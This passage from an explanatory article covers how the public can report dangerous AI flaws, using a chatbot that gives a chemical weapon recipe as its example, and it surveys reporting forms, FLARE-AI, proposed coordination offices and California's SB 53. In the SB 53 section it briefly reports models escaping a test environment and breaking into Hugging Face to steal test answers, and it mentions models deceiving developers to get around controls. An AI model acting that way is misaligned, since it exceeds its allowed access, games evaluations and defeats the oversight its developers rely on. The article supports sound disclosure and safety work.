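OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content is the only one of the 12 that lacks all three features. It is also the form designed for general users, so the potter would probably find it first. The figure of nine does not mean that most weapons findings can be published. For Anthropic, the survey covered the ordinary security form, not the weapons bounty, which has much stricter terms.

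The forms range from 7 fields on the one Bugcrowd hosts for OpenAI to 53 on the one for MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems. Finders told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted short forms, while recipients wanted more detail. A developer may need to know the model, the version and whether the user reached it through a website or another company's product. Most forms have only a field for the model's name or a blank box.

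Only two of the 12 forms, CERT/CC's and Google's, include a question about whether the finder has gone public or is about to. The people who handle reports called this information critical for deciding which to deal with first. A finder using any other form should volunteer it, because a finding posted an hour ago needs a very different response from one nobody else knows about.

### The potter fills in a form

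After their survey, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a shared form that takes a report through eight steps. The potter's report might go like this.

- Step 1 consists of three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already harmed anyone? She answers no. Could somebody with bad intentions use it? Yes. Does it involve child sexual abuse material? No. If she had answered yes to the last question, the form would have stopped and directed her to the proper authorities, because even possessing such material can be a crime. Her answers determine which questions she sees later.

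- Step 2 asks for her contact details and the system she used. She can leave her details out, but then nobody can ask her anything. If she doesn't know which version of the chatbot she had, she can say so.

- Steps 3 to 7 collect the substance, including what happened, what harm it could do to individuals and to society, and whether she plans to publish. There are up to 30 fields, of which six are compulsory. She can identify the chat session so that the developer can look it up, and leave the spaces for evidence and for instructions on repeating the result empty.

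- Step 8 produces a file that she can download, with a list of suggested recipients. The form selects likely developers, coordinators and databases in advance. She should deselect any database that publishes reports.

The form checks for child abuse images at the start but not for weapon instructions. A frightened user might paste in the full instructions and send them to every organisation on the list. A fourth opening question could prompt users to leave them out.

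She also can't assume that everyone on the list will get her report. When the form launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports only to "a few organizations", which Zhu and colleagues didn't name. Carnegie Mellon University confirms that one route leads to CERT/CC. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that didn't commit them to reading the reports. For now, the potter should download her report and email it to the developer as well.

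### A centre for flaws

The form is part of a larger plan that Longpre and 33 co-authors published in March 2025. As Longpre and Appel describe it, finders would use a standard report, and developers would promise not to sue those who followed the rules. Developers would also pay for reports of safety problems as well as security ones. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who might need it, from the suppliers of training data to the makers of apps, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the embargo and handle requests to extend it.

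The plan suits ordinary flaws well. If a model often gives wrong drug doses, every company that has built it into a medical app should hear about it quickly. The plan suits weapon recipes less well because most app makers could do nothing with the warning, and each of them might leak it. The centre would have to send the full details to a few recipients and a bare warning to the rest.

The plan also calls for finders to measure how often a model gives the bad answer. This is useful for drug doses, since a fault that appears in 40 of 100 attempts is more urgent than one that appears once. For a weapon recipe, the finder would have to request the recipe 100 times, so the developer should do the measuring instead.

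Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) reported that the team planned to build a prototype website and was talking to partners about a trial of the centre. The website became FLARE-AI, but the centre has made less progress. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for something like it and described FLARE-AI as a first step. CERT/CC already does part of the centre's work, but its methods come from ordinary software.

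### An office for dangerous capabilities

In an earlier proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) focused more on abilities that many models may soon share, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, than on faults that a developer can repair. They interviewed 66 experts and designed a system with three roles.

Finders, who include developers, contractors, government testers and independent researchers, report the capabilities they discover to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports, and defenders then act on the serious ones. Depending on the danger, the defenders might be government agencies, AI companies or businesses such as DNA manufacturers. The aim is to give them as much time as possible before the public, and therefore attackers, learn what AI can do.

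In one hypothetical example, academics find that a biological design tool can produce dangerous proteins that DNA screening doesn't recognise. They tell the developer, who must tell the coordinator. The coordinator alerts a group of health and defence agencies, which check the result in a laboratory and help DNA companies develop better screening.

This closely resembles what Eric Horvitz's team at Microsoft had found eight months earlier and was still keeping secret. Horvitz reached the DNA companies and the White House through his own contacts. The best argument for the proposed office is that it would provide the same access to people without such contacts.

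O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the office would need about $8 million a year at first to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. The office would be cheap if even one report prevented an attack. They expected five to ten companies to send most of the reports at first. They thought independent finders might send many less credible reports, though some of these could be important. They suggested giving high priority to reports from companies and known experts, which is reasonable but would put the potter's report near the back of the queue.

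The estimate may also be too low, since a few hundred mistaken warnings like Allan Brooks's would use up much of the office's capacity.

They considered four homes for the office:

- the Bureau of Industry and Security, which already received some reports on AI capabilities
- the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, which had technical expertise and was not a regulator
- CISA, which had experience of sharing warnings about cyberattacks
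- the Department of Energy, which had secret laboratories and nuclear expertise

Some finders may need legal reassurance before they say anything. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who gets nuclear secrets from a chatbot could face penalties for receiving or mishandling them, although it isn't clear how the relevant laws apply to AI. An official form that asked them to attach the chatbot's output could increase their legal risk.

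The plan had little chance to develop as described because it built on reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Carnegie Mellon University says recent federal initiatives have called for a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. That would cover part of the original idea, but it wouldn't obviously help someone trying to report that an AI gave them a chemical weapon recipe.

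### California's route for the public

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, goes further on paper. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to create a way for developers "or a member of the public" to report a critical safety incident. An amateur could easily write such a report, which, according to the text on Counsel Stack, must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model.

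The difficulty is that the definition of an incident requires somebody to have suffered harm already. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that leads to death or injury. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

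Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a fourth kind doesn't require harm, but covers only a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls. The potter's discovery doesn't qualify, because her recipe hasn't hurt anyone and the chatbot hasn't engaged in deception.

Much more alarming events may not qualify either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, which all define an incident the same way. They want the laws to cover warning signs as well as disasters. That would help the potter too, as long as the state could find people able to judge her report.

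Large developers have 15 days to report an incident, or less if someone is in imminent danger. California's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report could be very short because the threshold is so high.

### What to put in the first message

Since the official routes are patchy, worried people often ask experts informally. One rule biosecurity specialists give them is to disclose in whatever way most helps good actors relative to bad ones. An email from the potter to the developer does well by this rule, because the developer can act on it and an attacker never sees it. A public post is worse, because an attacker can use the recipe at once, while most well-meaning readers can't do anything about it.

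The rule is harder to apply when nobody can fix the problem, or when the finder doesn't know who the good actors are. A second piece of advice requires much less judgement: leave the dangerous details out of the first message. The potter might write something like this:

> "On Tuesday at about 9 p.m. your chatbot gave me what looks like instructions for a chemical weapon, during a conversation about pottery glazes. I haven't tested them or shown them to anyone, and I can't tell whether they would work. The conversation is still in my account. Who should look at it, and how should I send anything else you need?"

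This lets the company find the chat while revealing almost nothing to an eavesdropper. A message without evidence may get a slower reply, but she has offered the evidence, and someone can suggest a safe way to send it, perhaps after a phone call.

Amateurs also worry about wasting an important person's time. Some specialists say they would much rather hear a mistaken concern than see a real hazard spread because someone was too nervous to contact them. A famous scientist who is too busy to help may still know a junior colleague who can. The same specialists advise against searching for biological hazards just to have something to report.

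### How much a central office should keep

With a central office, the potter would not have to choose among a dozen addresses. The office could also notice when five people report the same weakness in five different chatbots, which no single company can do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that it grade each report independently, warn every affected company at once and publish figures on how quickly each one fixes its problems, so that a developer could no longer make a report disappear by ignoring it.

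The main objection is that the office would collect the most dangerous findings in one place, where a thief or a dishonest employee could take them all at once. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which is partly why FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of the reports.

Some invented figures help to show how large the added risk is. Suppose a finder sends a hazard to 12 organisations, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it within a year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

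1 − 0.99^12

or about 11%. If she also tells a central office with equally good security, the chance rises to about 12%. For any single hazard, then, the office adds very little risk. The real problem is that one leak from the office could release everybody's hazards together.

The size of that leak depends on how long the office keeps the methods it receives. An office that received 50 dangerous methods a year would hold about 12 at any time if it deleted each one after 90 days (50 × 90 ÷ 365), but 250 after five years if it never deleted any. After deleting a method, the office could usually recognise a repeat report from a short description that leaves the method out.

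O'Brien and colleagues similarly want the coordinator to collect only the information it needs to sort reports, under very strict security. The finder could send the full method directly to whichever developer or laboratory had to examine it. The coordinator would then know that a hazard existed and who was dealing with it, and anyone who stole its records would get a list of hazards instead of instructions. That list would still help attackers work out where to look, so it would need protection too.

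An office that works this way is probably worth having. It could start as a small telephone and email service, attached to CERT/CC or CAISI, that could call on weapons specialists. A government office could act on capabilities that no company can patch, but finders and developers may hesitate to report to it after Amazon's report led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 within days. A nonprofit might seem safer, but it would depend on government agencies for some of the expertise and most of the power to act.

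Whoever runs the office would also have to decide what to require of strangers who report to it. In Barton-Cooper and Gleave's version, the office would check the identity of everyone who submits a jailbreak and require a limited confidentiality agreement. That makes sense for professionals who will receive money and exchange sensitive details, but asking the same of a first-time caller would be a mistake. She only needs to give the name of the chatbot and the time of the conversation at first, and the office can decide later whether to trust her with information.
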